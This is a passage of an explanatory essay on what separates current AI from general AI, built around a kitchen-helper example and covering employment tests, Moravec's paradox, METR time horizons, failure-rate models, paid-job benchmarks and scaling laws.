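# What stands between today's AI and a general AI that is agile, reflective and interactive, and which advances could bring it sooner

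## What is being forecast

General AI, more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can do most of the work humans do, including work it wasn't specifically built or trained for. Narrow AI does one kind of task. For example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that it would have needed substantial reprogramming to work on another problem.

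Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, judge that the language models behind today's chatbots match or exceed most well-educated people at reading, writing and mathematics. Most human work also requires manual skill, some awareness of one's own mistakes, and dealing with other people. The forecasting question is when machines will manage all of these well enough to do ordinary work.

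### Soup in someone else's kitchen

Suppose Ana has broken her wrist, and a helper who has never seen her kitchen comes to her flat to make soup with her.

The onion rolls, the knife is blunt, one drawer sticks, and the lentils start to foam over while the helper has both hands full. Coping with this takes *agility*, meaning quick, well-adjusted physical action in surroundings that vary and change. No recipe specifies how hard to pull Ana's drawer, so the helper has to quickly find the right force by sight and touch.

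*Reflection* is a system's ability to judge what it knows, notice its own errors and change course. A kitchen helper with this ability, given two unlabelled jars of white crystals, realises that it can't tell the salt from the sugar before it adds a spoonful to the pot. If the soup later tastes flat, the helper works out whether it forgot the stock cube and what to do about it now. A machine that reliably does this counts as reflective here, whether or not it is conscious.

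*Interaction* means working through a task back and forth with people and software whose responses nobody can fully predict. For example, Ana says "a bit more", waves her good hand at "that cupboard", and drops the chilli from the plan because her sister is bringing a toddler. The grocery app lists cream as out of stock and offers a substitute.

Adams and colleagues based a test of general AI on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot starts at the front door of a home whose occupant has no connection with its developers. It has to knock or ring, explain itself, go in when invited, find the kitchen and the coffee things, make the coffee to the occupant's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but may not get physical help. The proposers thought most ten-year-olds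 could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of instruction and practice. They also thought the test would be very hard to cheat on. A designer could load the robot with a database of every coffee maker on the market, but scripting the hand movements for every machine, worktop and coffee tin would cost more than building a robot that can learn chores.

The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025) describes a robot that can prepare coffee in a busy kitchen. Coping with a busy room is part of the problem, but the full test also requires the robot to work in an unfamiliar house and follow a stranger's instructions. Making soup is harder still, mostly because it takes longer and an early mistake can spoil more of the later steps.

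### How a current model is made

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers set those values in two main stages.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text, often with images and sound as well, and have it predict each next piece from the pieces before. For example, given the fragment "add a pinch of", the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If it gives "salt" 20%, and the writer did write "salt", the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that raises that probability. After an immense number of these adjustments, the model predicts text very well and has learned a great deal about cooking, grammar, chemistry and many other subjects without anyone programming in the rules.

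A model that continues text well may still be poor at getting things done, so developers next train it with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Some scores come from people who compare answers, and others come from programs, such as one that runs the model's code to see whether it works. Scoring a dinner takes more time and money than scoring code this way.

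Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay as they are. Khoja and Hiscott describe current models as "frozen" at this point. A model can use the information available to it during a session (its context), but what it works out there does not change its weights.

By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. To act in the world, it needs a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. An *agent* is a model that uses a harness to pursue a goal through a series of actions, receiving the result of each before producing the next. For example, the harness might give the model the goal of ordering the cream and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a file for notes. The model writes a request to search the shop, and the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. If the result is "out of stock", the model writes a different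 request. The loop continues until the order goes through or the harness reaches a limit on attempts.

Robots can use the same arrangement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, expects off-the-shelf language and vision models to increasingly help robots understand what they need to do, decide where objects belong and keep track of a plan. The robot maker Figure has already connected OpenAI's models to its machines for this purpose, but another system still has to move the fingers. A robot's success or failure therefore depends on the model, harness and body together, and a forecaster who attributes it to the model alone will misidentify the obstacle.

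### The date depends on the target

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an *employment test*. Machines pass it when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and their progress is the fraction of those jobs they do acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints his sample of 22 occupations, which runs from financial examiner and paralegal to dishwasher and roofer's helper. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, records a refinement that counts the capability to automate a job, whether or not any employer has done so. When an interviewer later asked Nilsson for dates, he put the bar at around 80% of these jobs, done at least as well as humans do them.

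Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI differently, as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results, and made each worth ten points. They then gave two of OpenAI's models tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give people.

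| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
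| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total score matters less than the profile of scores across abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its use. They also grant that weights other than their equal ones would be reasonable. Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, warns that human tests can give misleading results for AI, since their designers built them to tell one person from another. Those designers can assume abilities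 that nearly everyone has, such as remembering what happened this morning. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many such simple abilities directly, which is how they found the zero for memory storage.

The two targets treat physical work differently. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind apart from its sensors and limbs, and they say that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could score 100% without being able to lift a plate. On Nilsson's list, by a rough count, eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual: housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, machine assembler and hand packer. A machine with no body that did all the other jobs perfectly would reach 14 out of 22, or 64%. To reach 80% it would need 18 jobs, including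 at least four of the manual ones. Even 64% is generous, because the other 14 include security guard and tour guide, which also involve some physical work.

In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, the AI researcher Paul Cohen remarked that a narrow area of science is easier for a machine than the common sense a home-help robot will need. This is one form of what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, and it means that machines will not master the simplest-sounding jobs first.

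The forecasts differ partly because their targets do. Khoja, a co-author of the ten-ability score, gave even odds that some company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. In a later note to his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Nilsson gave even odds that AI would reach the 80%-of-jobs target by 2050. The two guesses were made more than a decade apart, and AI changed a great deal in between, so the choice of target can't account for the whole gap. Still, one person could hold both views without contradiction, because they concern different targets.

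The employment test is also ambiguous. Nilsson's 80% could refer to kinds of job or to numbers of workers, and a few very common occupations might make the two measures differ greatly. MIRI also concedes that the test is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. Still, it matches the definition of general AI above more closely than the ten-ability profile does, because that definition covers most human work, including manual work. The profile is more useful for identifying what today's AI lacks.

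### Doing the job, or doing it the human way

"Human-level" AI can mean a system that matches human performance, getting results as good as a person's, or one that copies human mechanisms, using the same internal processes. People often switch between the two meanings, and some explicitly mean the second. Pei Wang, who is trying to build general-purpose AI, said in the *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that by "roughly as good as humans" he meant a system that follows roughly the same principles of information processing. Such a system need not have the same capabilities as a person, so it could meet his definition and still be unable to help with a task like making soup.

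A forecast about work only needs to consider the results a machine produces, not its method. A dishwasher gets plates clean even though it uses hot jets instead of a sponge. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also focuses on capabilities in its forecasting, because it thinks the benefits and risks come mostly from what machines can do. It adds that capabilities are probably easier to predict over long periods than the particular technology that will deliver them.

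Chess raises a serious objection, though. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. But they also cautioned, in a passage MIRI quotes, that there might be a device that was to chess what the wheel is to the leg, supremely effective but quite unlike the human method, and that it might teach us little about human thought. Machines did overtake the best players, and general AI did not follow. MIRI gives Google's early self-driving cars as a similar example. They relied on mapping roads in great detail beforehand, a "cheat" that would have been hard to foresee in the 1960s.

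Based on the chess evidence, I think how a system works matters as a clue to how broad its abilities are. If a robot makes soup by following a detailed map of one kitchen, we learn little about how it would do in another. But a robot that does well in a hundred kitchens its makers never saw has met the standard, even if its method is very unlike a person's.

The same reasoning applies to workarounds inside current systems. Hendrycks and colleagues object that developers make up for missing long-term memory by feeding models very long inputs, which gives a brittle impression of generality. The workaround may be adequate for cooking one evening's meal. Their stronger objection is that it doesn't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, as a great many jobs do.

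### The order of judgment

Asking when general AI will arrive combines several questions that rest on different kinds of evidence, so it is easier to take them one at a time. Suppose the helper is a robot and Ana wants it back every week.

1. Define the task. "Cook with Ana every Tuesday for a year, in her kitchen, to her taste" will do. "Be useful around the house" won't, because nobody could say when a machine had failed at it.
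2. Find the obstacle. In week five the robot still opens the wrong cupboard, although its cameras and hands work well. It isn't retaining what happened in weeks one to four.
3. Classify the obstacle. It may be an *engineering shortfall*, which known methods would remove with affordable amounts of data, computing, hardware and refinement. Or it may be a *conceptual gap*, which they would not remove at any affordable scale. A file of notes about cupboards might be enough. The knack of opening the sticky drawer may not fit in a file of notes.
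4. Read its present state from recent results on this task or one close to it, keeping track of which model, harness and robot produced them and when. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is a result from 2025.
5. Ask what would remove it: more recordings of people cooking, cheaper hands, a better harness, or a discovery that nobody has yet made.
6. Estimate a date, for each obstacle separately and only then for the task. Ana's robot has to wait for the slowest of them.

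## Why ordinary human tasks are hard for machines

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Programs were already solving algebra problems and playing checkers, and many researchers assumed that vision and common sense would soon follow, since any child has them. They were judging how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it feels to a person. This method fails for ordinary work in four ways, which need different remedies.

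### Old skills feel easy

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He explained this contrast, known as *Moravec's paradox*, by evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight, balance and grip for an immensely long time, so these skills have become intricate and efficient, and an engineer has more to reproduce. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and algebra feels hard partly because evolution has had little time to make people good at it.

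To stop the onion rolling across her chopping board, Ana has to see where it is, predict where it will be a moment later, and shape her hand to meet it without knocking the knife. She does this while talking. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, remarked that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", which is why people leave such skills out when they estimate how much a machine would have to do.

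The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't predict which ones will be easy or hard for AI. Such a selection could arise because people rarely cite tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as telling whether a light is on, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. The examples they remember are the ones where humans and machines differ. Anyone who looks only at those will conclude that what is easy for people is hard for machines, even if no such pattern holds across all tasks.

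A fair reply needs a list of abilities that wasn't chosen to show this contrast, and the ten-ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues comes close. GPT-5 got full marks only for mathematics and for reading and writing, which are recent human inventions. It did much worse at visual processing and worst at storing new memories, though animals could do both long before humans existed. GPT-5's better score for hearing fits this pattern less well, and ten scores from one model are a small sample.

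A 1994 forecast by the psychologist Steven Pinker is another fair test. He wrote that new machines would endanger stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe. So far he looks right about gardeners and cooks, but less so about receptionists, who mostly talk to people and schedule appointments.

Narayanan's objection defeats the stronger version of the paradox, which holds that the evolutionary age of a skill predicts how long machines will take to acquire it. Recognising faces is a very old skill, yet phones do it well because developers could get enormous numbers of photographs cheaply. The paradox is still useful as a warning to forecasters that how easily a ten-year-old can do a task does not indicate when a robot will be able to do it.

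### Know-how that nobody can state

Ana can tell when the onions are ready for the stock. If the helper asks how she knows, she'll say "they look soft", but that won't be enough for the helper to judge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

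The economist David Autor named this *Polanyi's paradox* in 2014 and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Conventional programs need explicit rules. Routine clerical and production work follows such rules, so computers replaced much of it. There are no such rules for managing a team or cleaning a cluttered room, so computers took over much less of the high-paid and low-paid work.

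Machine learning weakens this argument considerably, because a model needs examples instead of rules. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Strong Go players rely heavily on judgment that they can't put into words. AlphaGo analysed large numbers of games and acquired something that served the same purpose.

So the obstacle has moved from writing rules to finding examples. Examples of language already existed, since people had written billions of grammatical sentences without being able to state the grammar. But text mostly contains what people can put into words. Hardly anyone has recorded how hard a hand pulls on a kitchen drawer, or how the pull changes when the drawer starts to give. Some of this know-how is also local. Ana's drawer sticks in its own way, so a robot would have to learn to open it in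 her kitchen, however many other drawers a developer had recorded.

Office work also depends on local knowledge that employees have usually never written down, such as which client dislikes phone calls and which spreadsheet nobody trusts.

### Conditions that nobody can list

Nobody can list everything that must be true for an action in the real world to have its intended effect. This is called the *qualification problem*. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, illustrated it in 1980 with the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Someone can always add more conditions, such as that the boat has no hole in it, that it isn't chained to a tree, and that the river isn't frozen.

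Each of these conditions is easy to state once it occurs to someone, unlike the feel of a drawer, but there is no end to them. The instruction "Simmer the lentils for 25 minutes" works if the gas stays on, the pan is sound, the jar contains lentils and the toddler hasn't reached the stove. Rather than check all this before she starts, Ana assumes that things are normal and reacts when something looks wrong.

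Programmers who wrote household rules by hand faced this problem. A language model handles it much better because its training text describes a vast number of kitchen mishaps, so it can suggest turning off the gas without anyone having written a rule for that. Developers still face the problem when they test a machine. They can try it in ten thousand situations, and the next house will present one they didn't try. Nobody can foresee every condition a task depends on, so even ordinary work requires reflection, because the machine has to notice when one of those conditions has failed.

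### Many steps in a row

A machine might have every skill a task requires and still fail, because ordinary tasks are long. Suppose making soup takes 100 steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the meal. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting soup is *p* multiplied by itself 100 times:

- At 99% per step, it is 0.99^100, or 37%.
- At 99.9% per step, it is 0.999^100, or 90%.

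Someone who watched each robot chop one carrot could not tell which was better. Over 1,000 steps, closer to a week of housework, even the better robot's success rate falls to 37%. This is partly why a short demonstration is weak evidence about a whole job.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are final, but people often notice and fix theirs. Suppose the weaker robot still gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting harm, and its chance of finishing the soup rises from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes. Catching errors helps less when they can't be undone, such as adding a cup of sugar to the lentils.

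### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has turned the length of tasks into the field's best-known measure of progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

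1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. Each model, inside a harness, attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths and reads off where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

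A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help with the mixed group but not with the tasks it always failed, because those failures were not due to chance.

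### A constant chance of failure

The soup arithmetic suggests that success falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate would then fall with task length the way the number of atoms in a radioactive sample falls with time. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*).

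Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also gives the horizon at other success rates. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is *T* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32 *T*. That is about a third of *T*, which is consistent with three stretches at 80% each giving 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of *T*.

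Ord's formula did reasonably well on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time. The model's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. The formula did badly on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's results on the original suite as 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%, more than three times the measured value. METR's uncertainty range for the 50% horizon was very wide, but even its lower end, 110 minutes, would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

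Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*), where *T* is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that the constant failure rate he had proposed was probably wrong. He put *k* at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for the humans in METR's data.

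The table works out what each value implies.

| Failure rate during a task | 80% horizon, if the 50% horizon is 289 minutes | Success on a task 8 times as long as the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 93 minutes | 0.4% |
| Falling, typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 9% |
| Falling faster, humans (*k* = 0.37) | 14 minutes | 22% |

Opus 4.5's 27 minutes falls between the last two rows and would require a *k* of about 0.48, so Ord had expected this model to have a more human-like value. Hamilton's estimate was instead close to that of other AI agents. Ord says he is puzzled but suspects noise, since there is little data on any single model.

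The right-hand column matters more for long jobs. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's 2025 essay gives 6.25% as the constant-rate figure for 12 hours, but by his own squaring rule that is the figure for 6 hours.) Both Ord and Hamilton suggest that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Hamilton also found no link between a model's size and its *k*. Larger models fail less often overall, but scaling up hasn't visibly given them the human pattern of failure. He cautions against reading too much into this, because the smaller models failed so early that their *k* values are uncertain.

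The average failure rate may also seem to fall over time because the tasks differ in difficulty. Very hard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the average falls even if the rate within each task is constant. Differences in skill among testers have the same effect. METR's observation that GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length makes this explanation quite plausible, so we can't tell from the curves alone why success falls with task length.

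The data also don't settle how reliable the models are on short tasks. Someone who wants help with dinner every Tuesday cares a great deal about 99% reliability, but nobody has measured the 99% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time. Hamilton's formula and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Ord notes that their estimates of this horizon differ by a factor of 20. Hamilton estimates that telling the formulas apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

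### METR is running out of tasks

The horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By May the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives that model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. That ratio is closer to Ord's than Opus 4.5's was, which is another reason not to conclude much from any single model.

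These later values are much less certain than the earlier ones. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few were left. Of the enlarged suite's 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and since May METR's tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

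*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's update with new tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The figure is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend.

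The update also tested models on work that a program can't easily mark, and they did less well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measure is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace office workers. He points out that a program scores every task, that no task involves interacting with anyone else, and that few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. METR's researchers had already listed these differences from real work, and they found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because going from tasks that take people minutes to tasks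 that take them a working week within three years is a very large change on any fixed kind of work.

Ordinary work combines four difficulties: it can require physical skill, depend on unstated know-how, involve unforeseen conditions, and take many steps. METR's tasks mostly test the last of these, where AI has improved so quickly. They require no physical skill. Their instructions are meant to contain everything a newcomer needs, so little depends on unstated know-how, and their setting is closed, so few unforeseen conditions arise.

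Even within computer work, the time horizon depends on the kind of task. METR has found similar growth in other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some cases, length isn't a useful measure of difficulty. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) left a test out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by a factor of less than 1.28.

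### Whole paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real, paid jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, according to Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*. The jobs were worth more than $140,000 in total and had taken people 29 hours on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files, a budget and up to 24 hours. Professionals then judge whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's.

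The best model completed 2.5% of the jobs to that standard when the index started in October 2025. The record was 15.8% in July 2026. On 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

Astra appears in both sets of results, allowing a rough comparison. If it has a 50% horizon of about a working week, as METR's headline figures would suggest, it should complete more than half of a set of 29-hour jobs. Most of the jobs are probably shorter than that, since the median price was $200 and the average nearly $600. Yet Astra completed about a fifth. Unlike METR's tasks, the jobs include logos, sound effects and architectural drawings as well as code. They are also held to a different standard, because a professional judges whether a client would accept the finished job, while METR's tasks are scored by a program that checks whether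 the code runs. METR has seen the same effect in its own tests, where agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

AI still fails most often at jobs where many files have to agree, such as a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side, because one wall in the wrong place spoils the whole set.

Results from inside AI companies show the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates for its own research work in October 2026. Without human intervention, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. These numbers also test Ord's original model outside METR's suite. The second group of tasks is twice as long, so a constant failure rate would give a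 success rate of 46% squared, or 21%. OpenAI's estimate of 35% is higher, so success fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts, as it does in METR's data.

Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. By his calculation, agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider might do the same task up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four depends on Naam's own adjustments to OpenAI's data. He is right that a benchmark horizon is no guide to how much a company can delegate. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so agents are getting better at real work too.

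Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a newer test that makes agents find the relevant facts themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis released it in November 2026. In the test's finance example, the model has to search through about 2,000 files from a mock company takeover. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

Marcus complained in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a chart built on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. The Remote Labor Index has a related limit, because 41.3% is a share of jobs and a client can't use it to predict which jobs will fail. The index also leaves out manual work, conversations with the client and projects that run for months. The Center for AI Safety says the score has been doubling every three months, which roughly matches the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a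 year. The score can't double twice more, because that would take it past 100%. Every model has so far failed the remaining jobs, so the early rate of progress is a poor guide to how long they will take.

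## Telling an engineering shortfall from a conceptual gap

When Ana's robot opens the wrong cupboard in week five, the cause may be an engineering shortfall, which known methods would fix at an affordable cost, or a conceptual gap, which they would not. The difference affects forecasts of when the problem will be solved, because companies can plan for more data, more computing and better robot hands, but they can't predict when someone will have the new idea that a conceptual gap requires.

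"Known methods" include both making today's models bigger and using techniques that researchers have made work elsewhere but that no developer has yet built into a large model. The physicist Anthony Aguirre separated the two in Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*, where he estimated how machines would reach human level in abilities that the systems of mid-2024 lacked.

| Ability | By scaling up current techniques | By combining them with other known techniques | By developing new techniques |
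|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Learning and memory | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Acting in the physical world | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Knowing its own thoughts | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Predicting how the world will change | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Scaling up and combining known techniques both count as engineering, so Aguirre thought a conceptual gap unlikely for every ability in the table. He doesn't derive the numbers, and his row for reasoning adds up to 105%, so they are rough guesses. Four tests can give such guesses a firmer basis.

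### Has any system done it, at any cost?

Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million and six months on a robot that makes one pot of lentil soup in Ana's kitchen. Nobody would buy the robot, but the soup proves that known methods can produce that performance. The remaining work is to make the robot cheaper and more reliable.

A successful demonstration doesn't prove that the same methods would work on similar problems. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. A team may also film twenty attempts and publish the best. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of current AI, complained about such "demoware" in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, published in Scientific American. One of his examples was driverless cars, which companies had shown off for years without delivering. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in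 several American cities, so the early demonstrations were fair evidence that engineers could solve the problem, but poor evidence of how soon they would.

The fact that no machine has ever done the task is weaker evidence for a forecaster, because perhaps nobody has funded a serious attempt. People's ability to do it doesn't help either. Ana can make the soup herself, which shows that the job is physically possible, but not whether any known method would let a machine do it.

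### Does it improve predictably, and can anyone afford the improvement?

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improve according to power laws as developers add data, computing and weights. Under a power law, multiplying the computing by a given factor always cuts the error by the same fraction. Some of the trends held while the inputs grew more than ten-million-fold, according to a passage that Marcus quotes in Fortune (2025).

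If *C* is the amount of computing, the error is proportional to *C*^−*α*, where the exponent *α* describes how quickly the error falls as computing increases. Halving the error takes 2^(1/*α*) times as much computing. If the computing available grows by a factor *g* each year, reaching that amount takes ln 2 / (*α* ln *g*) years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, estimate that the computing used for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. The table uses fivefold growth.

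| Exponent *α* | Computing needed to halve the error | Years | Computing needed to cut the error to a tenth | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times | 8.6 | 10^20 times | 29 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 4.3 | 10^10 times | 14 |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 1.4 | about 2,200 times | 4.8 |

These exponents are illustrations, and nobody has measured one for making soup. Raising a robot's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, as in the 100-step soup example, means cutting its error rate to a tenth. That might take five years or a whole career, depending on the exponent, which is easy to overlook.

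These estimates also assume that computing keeps growing fivefold a year. With fourfold growth, halving the error at an exponent of 0.05 would take 10 years instead of 8.6. If growth stayed fivefold and better training methods also made each unit of computing three times as effective every year, it would take 5.1 years.

A smooth curve supports forecasts only of what it measures. For language models, that is usually the error in predicting the next piece of text, and Sarma and colleagues point out that its relationship to general intelligence is unclear. The curve may also flatten if training text runs short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of good public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032, and it is an open question whether model-generated text can fully replace it.

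A flat line can also mislead. A robot that used to fail at step 10 of making soup and now fails at step 90 still scores zero. Sarma and colleagues describe research that found this effect in language models, where some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When the researchers replaced pass-or-fail marks with a finer measure, much of the suddenness disappeared and they saw steady improvement. A score stuck at zero is therefore weak evidence of a conceptual gap unless someone has looked for partial progress.

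The trend is much less clear for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) accuses optimists of relying on the prestige of pretraining, which improved almost as regularly as a law of physics. He knows of no well-fitted public trend for training on checkable rewards, which are scores a program can compute reliably. He quotes an estimate that Ord pieced together from OpenAI's published charts. By that estimate, reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing to produce a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next.

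At fivefold annual growth, a million-fold increase takes 8.6 years, although developers can go faster for a while by shifting computing from pretraining. METR's time horizons kept doubling every few months in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with such a slow rate, at least for tasks that a program can grade.

### Does the whole work if a person replaces one part?

When a robot fails to make soup, the fault might be in its body, sensors or controller. An experimenter can find out by keeping the arms and cameras and having a person steer them remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation. If the person can make soup this way, the arms are good enough and the controller is at fault.

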